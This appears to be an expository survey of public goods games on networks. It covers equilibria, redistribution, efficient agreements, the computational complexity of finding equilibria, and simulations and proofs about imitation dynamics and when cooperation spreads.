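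People may also be unable to provide e* on their own. *Constrained public goods in networks* (Allouch and King, 2019) studies the case where nobody can give more than 1 unit, but everyone wants a total of k units, with k at least 1, from themselves and their neighbours. If k is a whole number, every network has an equilibrium in which everyone gives either the full unit or nothing. In such an equilibrium, each giver has at most k − 1 giving neighbours and each free rider has at least k. In a complete network of four players with k = 2, any two players can be the givers. In the three-leaf star with k = 2, only the leaves can be the givers, because each leaf's only neighbour is the centre, who can give at most 1 unit.

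If k is not a whole number, a full-or-nothing equilibrium may not exist. In the complete network with k = 1.5, a single giver leaves the others wanting another half unit, but if two players give fully, each would rather give only half, so someone has to give a partial amount. When a full-or-nothing equilibrium does exist for such a k, it is always stable, because a small enough change in what others give doesn't make any player want to change their own contribution.

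### Redistributing income

Economists had long known that when a good benefits everybody, moving income from one contributor to another can have no effect. Allouch (2015), in *On the private provision of public goods on networks*, asked whether this neutrality holds when people benefit only from their neighbours. It usually does not, and an example shows why.

If everyone wants equal amounts of private consumption and the public good, a player with income w whose neighbours give a total of Q gives half of w − Q. Two neighbours who both earn 30 therefore give 10 each, and each enjoys 20 of both goods. If the government moves 6 of income from one to the other, the poorer player gives 4 and the richer gives 16, so each still has 20 of both goods.

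Suppose three players are in a row, and the middle player has an income of 36 while each end player has 30. The middle player contributes 6 to the shared good and each end player contributes 12. The middle player has 30 of each good and the end players have 18. If the government takes 4 from one end player and gives it to the middle player, the middle player becomes worse off, with 28 of each good. Both end players become better off, with 19 of each good for the taxed player and 21 for the other.

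If the middle player and the taxed player had been alone, they could have undone the transfer, with the middle player giving 4 more and the taxed player 4 less. But the other end also benefits when the middle player gives more, and so gives less. The middle player makes up for that by giving more still, and both ends cut back again. In the new equilibrium the middle player has 4 more in income but receives 8 less in gifts from the ends. A government that wants to help somebody therefore needs to know who benefits from that person's spending. *A network approach to welfare* (2019) studies who gains and who loses from such transfers.

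### Different players, limited knowledge

Most of the results on specialised equilibria assume identical players, and small differences can overturn them. If two linked players want 1 and 1.2 units, the many possible splits disappear and the player who wants more provides everything. In the three-leaf star, if a single leaf wants slightly more than the centre does, the equilibrium in which the centre gives disappears. If the centre wants slightly more than the leaves, that equilibrium becomes stable. With b(x) = 2√x, a 5 per cent subsidy on the centre's cost raises the amount it wants to 1.11. The leaves then receive more than they want and don't react to small deviations, so the equilibrium doesn't unravel. The subsidy would not shift a star out of the equilibrium in which the leaves give, but it would stabilise the one in which the centre gives. The rule that every free rider needs two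 givers therefore depends on players being identical, which they rarely are in real communities.

Players need to know less about the network to stay in an equilibrium than to choose one. A player can play a best reply knowing only how much the neighbours provide. To settle on the better of two equilibria, the players would have to know who has many neighbours and who has few. Limited knowledge can also rule out some equilibria. Players who know only their own degree, as in the model of Galeotti and colleagues, cannot treat their neighbours differently. Two linked players with the same information and the same rule of behaviour must give the same amount, so one cannot provide for both. Players with more neighbours also expect to receive more and therefore give less, which rules out equilibria in which hubs provide the good.

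### What players could agree on

Elliott and Golub (2019), in *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, ask what players could achieve by agreement rather than by each deciding alone. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. To find such outcomes, they construct a benefits matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the amount of extra effort that player i would be willing to make in return for one more unit of effort from player j. It equals i's gain from that unit divided by i's net loss from one more unit of i's own effort. Elliott and Golub prove that an outcome in which everyone makes some effort is efficient exactly when the matrix's largest eigenvalue is 1.

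Suppose two neighbours with b(x) = 2√x and c = 1 together provide T. One more unit from the neighbour is worth 1/√T to a player. Providing a unit costs the player 1 but also brings a benefit of 1/√T, so the net cost is 1 − 1/√T. The ratio of the benefit from the neighbour's unit to this net cost is 1/(√T − 1) for both players, which is also the largest eigenvalue. At T = 2.25 it is 2, so each would provide two more units in return for one from the other, and both gain if both provide more. At T = 9 it is 1/2, and both gain by cutting back. At T = 4 it is 1, and no change can help both. Without an agreement, they provide a total of 1.

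The general proof uses the same idea. If the largest eigenvalue is above 1, its eigenvector gives an extra effort for each player such that what each receives is worth more than what they put in. If it is below 1, everyone gains by cutting efforts in the proportions given by the eigenvector. If it is exactly 1, there are weights for the players such that the outcome maximises the weighted sum of their payoffs, so no change can help one player without hurting another.

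When there are more than two players, they can return favours indirectly, in a circle. In Elliott and Golub's example, three towns pollute one another. Wind carries air pollution from X to Y and Z, and from Y to Z, while a river carries Z's waste to X but not to Y. With numbers added for illustration, X values a unit of clean-up by Z at 1.5 units of its own clean-up. Z values a unit by X at 0.4 and a unit by Y at 0.5, and Y values a unit by X at 0.8. X and Z cannot strike a deal between themselves, because 1.5 × 0.4 is 0.6, which is less than 1. Y cannot strike a deal with either town, because Y's clean-up does not help X and Z's clean-up does not help Y.

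Together, all three can gain: if X cleans up 1 unit, Y 0.75 and Z 0.7, then X receives the equivalent of 1.05, Y 0.8 and Z 0.775. The largest eigenvalue is about 1.08. The agreement fails if any of the three stays out, so each is essential in Elliott and Golub's sense. An essential player may provide little benefit to the others. In another of their examples, with four players, the only essential player is the one who provides the smallest benefits, because every cycle of benefits passes through that player. An essential player can differ from Ballester and colleagues' key player, who matters because others work harder in response to that player's effort.

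Many outcomes are efficient, but they differ in how much each player contributes. Elliott and Golub concentrate on Lindahl outcomes, named after the economist Erik Lindahl. Each player pays a personal price for every unit of the others' effort and earns a price for their own, and at these prices everyone prefers the same outcome. Each player's contribution then equals the sum of the others' contributions, weighted by their value to that player. No group could do better by leaving to make its own agreement if the remaining players then made no effort.

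How much each player gives under the agreement depends on where they start, though. When one of two linked players begins by giving 1 and the other nothing, the Lindahl outcome adds 1.5 to each contribution, bringing them to 2.5 and 1.5. Both players gain 0.5, but the one who was the sole contributor before the agreement still gives more.

The theory includes no way to make players keep their agreement. At T = 4, a neighbour gets back only half of what they put into a unit, so each would gain by giving less than agreed. Elliott and Golub have in mind settings with institutions that hold people to their commitments, such as treaties and research consortia. Neighbouring farmers may have no such institution, but they meet again next season and can stop sharing with someone who has stopped giving.

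## How hard it is to compute an equilibrium

An equilibrium is a useful prediction only if players can reach it. If a simple routine, such as taking turns to play a best reply, always led them to one quickly, a computer could find an equilibrium quickly by simulating that routine. So if no fast method for finding an equilibrium exists, no simple routine reaches one quickly on every network, and a planner trying to predict where play will end has the same problem as the players.

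Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Trying every combination of choices is not fast, since 100 players with two choices each have about 10³⁰ combinations. A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check and a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. PPAD is a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find, and a PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class.

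Computing an equilibrium of the snow game is easy because its equilibria are the maximal independent sets, which can be built quickly, one player at a time. Small changes to the game can make an equilibrium hard to compute.

### Players with two choices

*Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) studies a general game in which each player either invests or does not. A player's payoff is g(m), where m is the number of investors among the player and their neighbours, minus a cost c if the player invests. The benefit g can have any shape as long as it never falls as m rises, and both g and c may differ between players.

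A player's best reply depends only on how many neighbours invest, so a list of ones and zeros, called the best-response pattern, records the player's best replies. The first entry is the best reply when no neighbours invest, the second when one does, and so on, with 1 for investing and 0 for not investing. The snow game has the pattern 1, 0, 0, 0, …, and someone who adopts new software once two neighbours have it has the pattern 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, ….

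Some of these games have no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which nobody randomises. Suppose two linked players can each invest at a cost of 1. Player A gains 2 only if both invest, while player B gains 2 if either invests. If neither invests, B wants to. Once B invests, A wants to as well. B then wants to stop, and then so does A, which returns them to the start.

Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a game has a pure equilibrium. Their proof adds one player, linked to everybody, to a network on which everyone plays the snow game. The extra player invests if at least one but fewer than k neighbours do. If the others settle on fewer than k investors, the extra player invests, everyone else stops, the extra player stops too, and the others start again. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium exactly when the network contains k players with no links among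 them, and deciding whether it does is a standard NP-complete problem.

Yu and colleagues also found fast methods for two kinds of network. On a complete network, the method only has to test each possible number of investors. On a tree, which is a network without loops, the method works inwards from the ends, listing which choices by each player fit each choice by the next player along. It then reads off an equilibrium on the way back. *A Refined Study of the Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Games* (Yang and Wang, 2020) extended the tree result to networks that are close enough to trees. It also found and repaired a mistake in Yu and colleagues' proof for identical players. The repaired proof needs players who are exactly indifferent when three neighbours invest, which would be a coincidence in practice.

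### One-way benefits

Finding an equilibrium of the snow game becomes hard when benefits flow only one way. As in the model with continuous amounts, a loop of three players, each of whom benefits only from the one before, has no equilibrium in which each player gives either 1 or nothing. But it has a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomise. If clearing reduces a player's payoff by 0.4, each player clears with probability 0.6, and clearing and waiting both have an expected payoff of 0.6.

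*Public Goods Games in Directed Networks* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2021) uses such loops to prove that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables. Two players with a mutual link can represent a variable, because exactly one of them gives. A loop of three can represent a condition, because it settles only if someone outside gives to one of its members. Connecting pairs to loops turns any 3-SAT problem into a network that has a pure equilibrium exactly when the problem has a solution.

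They then classify every pattern for identical players on one-way networks. Patterns that start with 0 are easy, because nobody contributing is an equilibrium. The pattern in which everyone always contributes is also easy. The only other easy pattern is 1, 0, 1, 0, …, where each player's choice depends only on whether the number of contributing neighbours is odd or even, so a computer can solve the equilibrium conditions like a set of linear equations. For every other pattern, the problem is NP-complete.

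Mixed equilibria always exist, but Papadimitriou and Peng show that finding one in the snow game is PPAD-hard even on sparse networks, where nobody has more than three links in either direction. In Bramoullé and Kranton's game, where players choose how much to contribute, a pure equilibrium always exists on one-way networks too, but finding one there is PPAD-hard.

### Which patterns are hard

Gilboa and Nisan (2022), in *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs*, asked the same question about mutual links, with identical players who are never indifferent. If players contribute only when exactly one neighbour does, nobody contributing is always an equilibrium, but deciding whether there is another is NP-complete. On a line, there is another with two, five or eight players but not with three, four or six. If players instead contribute when at most one neighbour does, there is always an equilibrium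 with contributors, and a fast algorithm finds one.

Earlier work could not settle the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, …, in which players contribute if none or two of their neighbours do. *A Characterization of Complexity in Public Goods Games* (Gilboa, 2023) gives a network of nine players on which this pattern has no pure equilibrium. The network is a chain of four triangles, each sharing one corner with the next. Every triangle has a corner that belongs to no other triangle. The player there contributes only if the players at the other two corners make the same choice, so in equilibrium each triangle would contain either one contributor or three.

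A player who belonged to two triangles and did not contribute would have one contributing neighbour in each, and with two contributing neighbours would want to contribute. All three shared players must therefore contribute. But then everyone in the two middle triangles contributes, so the player in the centre of the chain has four contributing neighbours and wants to stop.

Gilboa proves that the problem is NP-complete for every pattern with a finite number of ones, except those that consist of ones followed only by zeros. Klimm and Stahlberg (2023) prove in *Complexity of equilibria in binary public goods games on undirected graphs* that it is easy for the remaining patterns. In these patterns, a player contributes as long as the number of contributing neighbours is below a threshold, which can differ between players. A pure equilibrium always exists, and players who take turns playing a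 best reply reach one quickly.

Play must stop because the game has a potential function like the one in the linear model. The function is the sum of the contributors' thresholds, each reduced by ½, minus the number of links between contributors. Every switch to a best reply raises it by at least ½, and it has an upper bound. With 100 players and 300 links, play stops within 1,900 switches.

This argument weakens if some links are so much stronger than others that one neighbour counts as much as thousands. A pure equilibrium still exists, but each step may raise the total by only a tiny fraction of the amount it has to rise. Klimm and Stahlberg show that finding an equilibrium is then complete for PLS, the class of problems that ask for a state no single change can improve. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving these problems.

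The table shows how the main patterns compare. With mutual links, the question is whether there is an equilibrium with at least one contributor.

| Pattern | A player contributes if | Mutual links | One-way links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, … | No neighbour does | Always exists, easy to find | NP-complete |
| 1, 1, 0, 0, … | At most one does | Always exists, easy to find | NP-complete |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, … | At least two do | Easy to decide | Nobody contributing is an equilibrium |
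| 0, 1, 0, 0, … | Exactly one does | NP-complete | Nobody contributing is an equilibrium |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, … | None or two do | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, … | An even number do | Easy to decide | Easy to decide |

Computing an equilibrium for identical players with mutual links is thus hard mainly when they want some neighbours to contribute but not too many. Gilboa's example is a joint project that is pointless with too few people and gains nothing from more once enough have joined. Gilboa left the patterns with infinitely many ones partly open.

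### Limited sharing and approximate equilibria

*Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* analyses games in which each contributor can share with up to k of the players they link to, just as a driver can offer lifts only to people on their route, and only to as many as the car can seat. For k = 1, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete in general but easy if every player can be reached from every other by following the links. For k of 2 or more, that condition does not make the problem easy. Mixed equilibria are easy to find for k = 1 and PPAD-hard to find for larger k.

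The equilibria can also be wasteful. A car carries at most k + 1 people, so at least one person in k + 1 must drive, and at worst everyone does. The paper proves that the worst pure equilibrium can use arbitrarily close to k + 1 times the minimum number of cars, and that even the best pure equilibrium can use about k times the minimum.

If exact equilibria are hard to find, players might settle for nearly optimal choices. In an approximate equilibrium with error ε, every action that a player sometimes takes earns within ε of the best one. If clearing snow lowers a player's payoff by 0.4, then everybody clearing is an approximate equilibrium with error 0.4, because nobody can gain more than that by stopping. Finding this equilibrium takes no computation. Do Dinh and Hollender (2024) prove in *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games* that finding anything better than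 this kind of trivial answer on every one-way network is PPAD-hard.

Their proof needs players who benefit from many others. In *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) show that if no player benefits from more than two others and clearing costs 0.5, a fast method reduces the error from 0.5 to about 0.12. They also consider a weaker standard, which measures only a player's average loss. For example, someone who clears half the time when waiting would be better by 0.4 loses 0.2 on average. By this standard, a fast method keeps the error within 4/27, or about 0.15, on every one-way network and at every cost.

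Papadimitriou and Peng's PPAD proof uses a simpler game, the threshold game, for which 1/6 is known to be the smallest error that can be reached quickly. Each player chooses a number between 0 and 1. It should be 1 if the numbers of the players who influence them add up to less than 1/2, and 0 if they add up to more. With an error of 1/6, players only have to choose at least 5/6 if the sum is below 1/3, and at most 1/6 if it is above 2/3. Finding an equilibrium with any smaller error is PPAD-hard.

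Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a short method that achieves 1/6. Players whom nobody influences choose 5/6, and those with two or more influences choose 1/6. Since everyone chooses at least 1/6, two influences add up to at least 1/3, so 1/6 is never wrong for these players. A player with one influence chooses 1/6 if that influence chose 5/6, and 5/6 if it chose 1/6. The remaining players are in loops where everybody has one influence, or are influenced by such loops, and they can all choose 1/3.

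### Changing the links

A planner might change the network to produce a better equilibrium. In *Inducing Equilibria in Networked Public Goods Games through Network Structure Modification*, Kempe, Yu and Vorobeychik (2020) assume that adding or removing each link has a price and that the planner has a fixed budget. The difficulty of the planner's problem depends on the goal.

| Goal | Returns to investment rise, fall, or rise and then fall | Any other returns allowed |
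|---|---|---|
| Everyone invests | Fast method | NP-hard |
| Exactly a chosen group invests | Fast method | NP-hard |
| At least a chosen group invests | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| At least r players invest | NP-hard | NP-hard |

If the planner has decided exactly who should invest, each player's incentives set a range for how many of their neighbours should be investors. The planner then has to find the cheapest set of links that puts every player within their range. Kempe and colleagues turn this into a matching problem, which asks for the cheapest way to pair things off and can be solved quickly with well-known algorithms. If the goal leaves open who else invests, the problem becomes hard because the planner also has to search through possible groups of investors.

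More investment does not always mean higher payoffs. To get everyone to clear in the snow game, the planner would have to close every path, which leaves the twelve households with a total payoff of 7.2 instead of 11.2. The method also guarantees only that the desired outcome is an equilibrium, not that players will choose it. If a planner adds links until it is an equilibrium for everyone to adopt some software, it is usually still an equilibrium for nobody to adopt it. *Altruism Design in Networked Public Goods Games* (2021) instead considers changing who cares about whom, for example through introductions or community meetings, while keeping the benefits the same.

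### What the hardness results assume

The NP-hardness results assume that NP-complete problems have no fast solution, and the PPAD-hardness results assume the same of PPAD-complete problems. Neither assumption has been proven or refuted. In October 2026, two papers refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Claims that relied on this hypothesis to show that finding an equilibrium takes exponential time have therefore lost their support.

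None of the hardness results above relied on the refuted hypothesis, but its refutation affects how long some of these problems take to solve. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists finding a large set of players with no links between them among the problems that now have faster-than-exponential algorithms. In the snow game, this means finding the equilibrium with the most contributors. The gain is theoretical for now. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that algorithms of this type save no time on 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

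These results are all about the worst case. If their assumptions hold, no fast method works on every network, but the networks in the proofs are built to be difficult. Yang and Wang, for instance, prove that finding the choices with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, even if no two players are more than four links apart. Some players in their construction benefit less when others invest, which is odd for a public good.

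Simple methods may do well on friendship networks, because these are not designed to encode logic puzzles. Yu and colleagues tried a method in which players take turns playing best replies. They ran it from several starting points and kept the result in which the largest gain any player could make by switching was smallest. In their experiments this usually came close to an equilibrium. Friendship networks are also highly clustered, so the fast methods for tree-like networks may not apply to them.

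## Simulations of players who copy successful neighbours

A player who copies a successful neighbour only needs to see who did well, and doesn't have to compute an equilibrium. But the outcome of copying is hard to work out by hand on most networks, so researchers began by simulating it.

In each of many rounds, every player plays a prisoner's dilemma with all its neighbours, adds up its payoffs and may then copy a neighbour who earned more. The ring of ten players in the first section used imitate-the-best, in which each player copies the top earner among itself and its neighbours. Under proportional imitation, a player picks one neighbour at random and copies it with a probability proportional to how much more that neighbour earned.

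Many of these studies use simplified payoffs in which two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator earns T > 1 (the temptation to defect), and every other payoff is 0. Unlike in the donation game, a cooperator who meets a defector loses nothing. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that adding a small loss in this case leaves the qualitative results unchanged.

### The edge of a block

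Suppose the players sit on a square lattice and each plays with the eight players around it. One large block cooperates and another defects. The table gives payoffs near the boundary, with T = 1.65 as an example.

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Payoff | With T = 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside the block | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cooperator on a straight edge | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Defector on a straight edge | 3 | 3T | 4.95 |
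| Defector at the corner of a defecting block | 5 | 5T | 8.25 |
| Defector inside the block | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under imitate-the-best, a cooperator on the edge keeps cooperating because the cooperator behind it earns 8. A defector on the edge has neighbouring cooperators that earn 5 and defectors that earn 4.95, so it switches to cooperating, and the cooperating block advances by one row. A defector at a corner of the defecting block earns 8.25, more than any cooperator can, so the cooperators around it switch to defecting.

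Cooperators therefore gain along straight edges if T is below 5/3, and defectors gain at corners if T is above 8/5. *Spatial Games* (Nowak, 2006) simulates a lattice of 100 by 100 players. Cooperators dominate when T is below 8/5 and defectors dominate when it is above 5/3, but the final numbers depend heavily on the starting pattern. When T is between these values, clusters of cooperators keep growing, colliding and breaking up, and cooperators make up about 30 per cent of the population from most starting points.

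Cooperators need cooperating neighbours to survive under this rule. A single cooperator among defectors earns nothing and disappears in one round. Defectors do best when they are rare. A single defector among cooperators earns 8T, so its eight neighbours copy it, but the nine defectors then earn at most 5T each. If T is below 6/5, the eight neighbours return to cooperating in the next round.

Martin Nowak and Robert May introduced this model in 1992. In their version each player also played against itself, which makes sense if a site stands for a group rather than one individual. This adds 1 to every cooperator's payoff, so the comparisons become 6 against 3T and 9 against 5T, and cooperators and defectors can both spread when T is between 1.8 and 2. May recounts in *Necessity and Chance* that the cooperators' share in this range fluctuates around 0.318 for almost any starting pattern.

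May also gives a rough calculation of that share. If one defector starts in a world of cooperators, the area it affects forms a square after 2, 4, 8, 16 rounds and so on. Between those times the square grows at its corners and wears away along its sides. Adding up the cooperators in the worn-away parts gives a long-run share of 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 0.318. May did not know why the same number fits the irregular patterns that grow from random starts. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* (2026) links the onset of such chaos more generally to the point where characteristic small patterns of players become unstable.

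### Updating together or one at a time

In Nowak and May's simulations, all players update their strategies at the same moment. Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected in 1993 that players in most social or biological settings are not synchronised in this way. They repeated the simulation with one defector in the middle of a 99 by 99 lattice of cooperators, but updated one player at a time. Within about a hundred generations, every player was defecting. The same thing happened whenever there was at least one defector at the start.

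Part of the reason is visible at a straight edge between cooperators and defectors. If T = 1.9 and players also play against themselves, cooperators on the edge earn 6 and defectors on the edge earn 5.7, so an edge defector that updates alone switches to cooperation. This gives the defectors on either side of it a fourth cooperating neighbour, and they now earn 7.6. The cooperators next to the newcomer earn only 7, so the newcomer goes back to defecting on its next turn. When everybody moves at once, the whole row switches together, and no defector is left beside the newcomers to profit from them. A defector at a corner earns 9.5, more than the 9 a cooperator can reach, whether or not players move together. Updating one player at a time therefore removes the cooperators' gains along long edges but not the defectors' gains at corners.

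May replied that cooperators and defectors still coexist over a broad range of T when players update continuously, when sites lie at irregular positions, or when players sometimes copy a lower-scoring neighbour. In Nowak's example, where T = 1.59, players do not play against themselves and they update one at a time, a block of nine cooperators spreads through a population of defectors. At this T, a corner defector earns 7.95, slightly less than a cooperator inside a block. But random updating also roughens the boundaries, which favours defectors.

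The shifting patterns in Nowak and May's special range of T, and the fixed share of cooperators that goes with them, appear only when all players update at once, but cooperation survives at lower temptations even when they don't. Huberman and Glance also found that when players acted on out-of-date scores, cooperation rose with the length of the delay. Later work mostly accepted their point about simultaneous updating, and updating players one at a time is now standard, according to the review *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026).

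### The snowdrift game

In *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (2002), Christoph Hauert systematically compared lattices with well-mixed populations and found that space helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma only for a small range of payoffs. In 2004, Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that space often harms cooperators in the snowdrift game.

In the snowdrift game with b = 1.25 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 0.75 each, a lone cooperator earns 0.25, a defector who meets a cooperator earns 1.25, and two defectors earn nothing. When cooperators are rare in a well-mixed population, they earn 0.25 per encounter, while defectors mostly meet each other and earn almost nothing. Cooperators therefore spread until they make up a third of the population, where both strategies earn the same.

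On a lattice where everybody has four neighbours, a single cooperator surrounded by defectors earns 4 × 0.25 = 1, while each of its neighbours earns 1.25 from it. The cooperator helps others as much as before, but all the benefit now goes to the four players it is competing with, so copying eliminates it. If b is barely larger than c, the payoffs are close to those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma with T = 2, which is too high for blocks of cooperators to expand on the eight-neighbour lattice. A well-mixed population would still keep a few cooperators.

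In the snowdrift game, cooperators who start side by side do better than a lone cooperator, but they don't form the compact blocks seen in the prisoner's dilemma. A player does best by doing the opposite of their neighbours, and the clusters on EvoLudo, Hauert's website of interactive simulations, are small and thread-like. Hauert concludes in *Evolutionary Dynamics* that spatial structure tends to harm cooperation in this game and may remove it altogether. If players can cooperate with any probability, rather than always or never, a lattice helps cooperation when players update one at a time and hinders it when they all update together, according to EvoLudo's *Cooperation in structured populations*.

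### Hubs

Every player on a lattice has the same number of neighbours, whereas on a scale-free network a few players have many more than the rest. In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game on scale-free networks, and cooperation prevailed over the whole range of payoffs they tried.

Hubs explain this, because a hub tends to keep cooperating once it cooperates but tends not to keep defecting. Suppose a hub has 100 neighbours, of whom 20 cooperate, and T is 1.9. If the hub cooperates, it earns 20. A defector with four links earns at most 7.6, even if it exploits all four neighbours, so the hub has no reason to copy it. The defector may well copy the hub, which then earns more. If the hub defects, it earns 38 at first, but its neighbours copy it too, and once they all defect it earns nothing. Eventually one of them copies a cooperator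 elsewhere and earns more than the hub, which may then copy it.

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, separated the effect of unequal degrees from the effect of how hubs connect to each other. They simulated 10,000 players on two kinds of scale-free network with the same distribution of degrees. One had random links, and the other came from the usual growth process, which also tends to link the biggest hubs to one another. On the random network, cooperators already did much better than in a well-mixed population, even though its many long-range links stop compact clusters from forming. On the grown network, cooperators eliminated defectors throughout the snowdrift game, and in the prisoner's dilemma a higher T no longer threatened them. They were still hurt by the loss a cooperator takes when it meets a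 defector. The simplified payoffs set this loss to zero, so a study of hubs that uses only those payoffs leaves out the greater danger to cooperation.

Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2008) applied the idea to the group public goods game and found that scale-free networks helped cooperation most when each player contributed a fixed total, however many groups it belonged to. In a star with 100 outer players, for example, the hub belongs to 101 groups and puts 1/101 into each. All but one of these groups are pairs, so the hub gets back half of each multiplied contribution to them. If the multiplier r is 3 and nobody else contributes, the hub gets back 1.49 for its contribution of 1, a net gain of 0.49, while each outer player earns only 0.015. The outer players therefore tend to copy the hub. On a square lattice, a lone contributor who splits the same total among its five groups of five gets back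 only 0.6, a net loss of 0.4, and so does worse than its neighbours.

The copying rule also matters. *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* reran the prisoner's dilemma on scale-free networks and found that the results depended strongly on the dynamics of the game, so the network's shape matters less than the first simulations suggested.

### Costly links and averaged payoffs

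In the hub example, the hub did well mostly because it played often and never lost anything on a link. Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, charged every player a cost h for each link, as if keeping up a contact took time or money. With h = 0.3, the hub that earned 20 earns 20 − 30 = −10. A defector with four links and no cooperating neighbours earns −1.2, so the hub has reason to copy it.

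Masuda compared scale-free networks of 5,000 players, with an average of eight links, to random networks in which everyone had exactly eight. On the random networks the cost per link, h, made no difference because everyone had the same total cost. On scale-free networks, players with more links earned more only when h was below about 0.24. At h = 0.3, scale-free networks had more cooperators than random ones only when T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, was at most 1.4. At h = 0.6 that limit fell to 1.1, and at h = 1 the advantage was gone. Above about h = 2 scale-free networks seemed to do better again, but only because players with few links kept their initial strategies for a very long time, sometimes more than 300,000 generations.

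The cost has this effect even though it changes nobody's incentives. Every player pays it whether they cooperate or defect, so the best replies and Nash equilibria stay the same. It matters only because players with different numbers of links compare their total scores. Comparing averages instead removes the effect of the cost, since h then lowers everyone's score equally, but it also weakens the hubs. For example, a cooperating hub with 20 cooperators among its 100 neighbours averages 0.2 even without the cost, while a defector with one cooperator among its four neighbours averages 0.475. Masuda notes that averaging reduces the gain in cooperation on scale-free networks.

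Whether it is more realistic for players to compare total or average payoffs depends on what people notice about each other. A shopkeeper with a hundred customers earns income from all of them, and a rival may copy whoever is richest. But someone deciding how to treat friends may look at how well a typical friendship goes, in which case having more friends is not an advantage in itself.

### What the programmer supplies

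As May points out, nearly all earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma had relied on players who remember past encounters and expect to meet again. Nowak and May's players have no memory and still keep cooperation going, and this one simulation is enough to refute the claim that cooperation requires memory. But a simulation cannot show that people or animals copy successful neighbours, because the programmer supplied the copying rule.

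How closely players attend to payoffs can also change the outcome. In the same 2026 review, Wang and colleagues show this on a 100 by 100 lattice with T = 1.7, using a rule in which a player's neighbours compete to pass on their strategy to that player's site. When payoffs barely affected who won, one strategy soon took over the whole lattice. When payoffs mattered ten times as much, cooperators and defectors coexisted in changing clusters. Only observing real people can show which case is closer to their behaviour. An experiment with human players found no gain in cooperation on networks with hubs.

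Wang and colleagues add that simulations are easy to run but hard to interpret. A laptop can simulate a lattice of 160,000 players, but the result doesn't show why the players behave as they do, or whether they would do the same with other payoffs. Exact calculations can answer those questions, though mostly for cases where payoffs barely affect whom players copy, and nobody has done them for many more than 5,000 players on networks of arbitrary shape. The best-known result comes from an approximation for such cases. If everyone has k neighbours, cooperation spreads when its benefit is more than k times its cost.

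## Proofs about when copying favours cooperation

Copying involves chance, so one run can end in full cooperation and another from the same starting point in full defection. A proof must therefore be about probabilities, and it needs an exact rule for how players copy, called an update rule. The most common one is death-birth updating. In each step, a random player drops its strategy and copies one of its neighbours, favouring those who earned more. In the biological interpretation, the player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the gap with their offspring.

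The strength of selection, s, measures how strongly individuals prefer to copy neighbours with higher payoffs. The chance of copying a neighbour is proportional to 1 + s × payoff. If s is 0.01, an individual choosing between two neighbours who earned 5 and 1 has a 51 per cent chance of copying the first and a 49 per cent chance of copying the second. Proofs usually assume weak selection, which means that s is close to zero, on the grounds that many things besides this one game affect how well an individual does.

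One strategy eventually disappears, and it cannot return because players only copy each other. A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that it takes over the whole population after starting with one player. If payoffs had no effect, everyone's strategy would still eventually come from one of the N original players. Their chances of being that source add up to 1, so a single cooperator in a random position would take over with probability 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if payoffs raise this probability above 1/N. Even then, a lone cooperator among 100 players may still die out 98 times in 100.

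### Why the benefit must exceed k times the cost

In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006), Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues worked out the donation game on a ring exactly. The cooperators descended from one player always form an unbroken row, so only the two ends of the row matter. Suppose the last cooperator in the row drops its strategy and copies a neighbour. One neighbour is a cooperator with another cooperator on its far side, and the other is a defector with another defector on its far side. Both got the same from the player between them, so that part cancels out, leaving b − 2c for the cooperator and 0 for the defector. The comparison is the same if the first defector beyond the row drops its strategy. In a large population, the row therefore tends to grow if b is more than 2c.

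With more than two neighbours, cooperators form ragged patches that break apart, and an exact calculation is much harder. Ohtsuki and colleagues used pair approximation, which tracks only how often neighbours have the same strategy. Under weak selection, this frequency settles quickly, while the overall share of cooperators, x, changes slowly. Apart from the contested place, a cooperator then has k − 1 neighbours, of which 1 + (k − 2)x are cooperators on average, while a defector has (k − 2)x cooperators among its k − 1. The cooperator has one more because it probably got its strategy from a neighbour or passed it on to one.

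If k is 4 and half the players cooperate, a cooperator has two cooperators among its three other neighbours and a defector has one. The cooperator earns 2b − 4c and the defector earns b, so the cooperator earns more if b > 4c. In general, a cooperator gains b from having one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has, and loses kc by cooperating, so selection favours cooperation if b/c > k. Ohtsuki and colleagues compare this to Hamilton's rule, under which selection can favour helping a relative if b/c exceeds 1 divided by relatedness. On a network, 1/k takes the place of relatedness.

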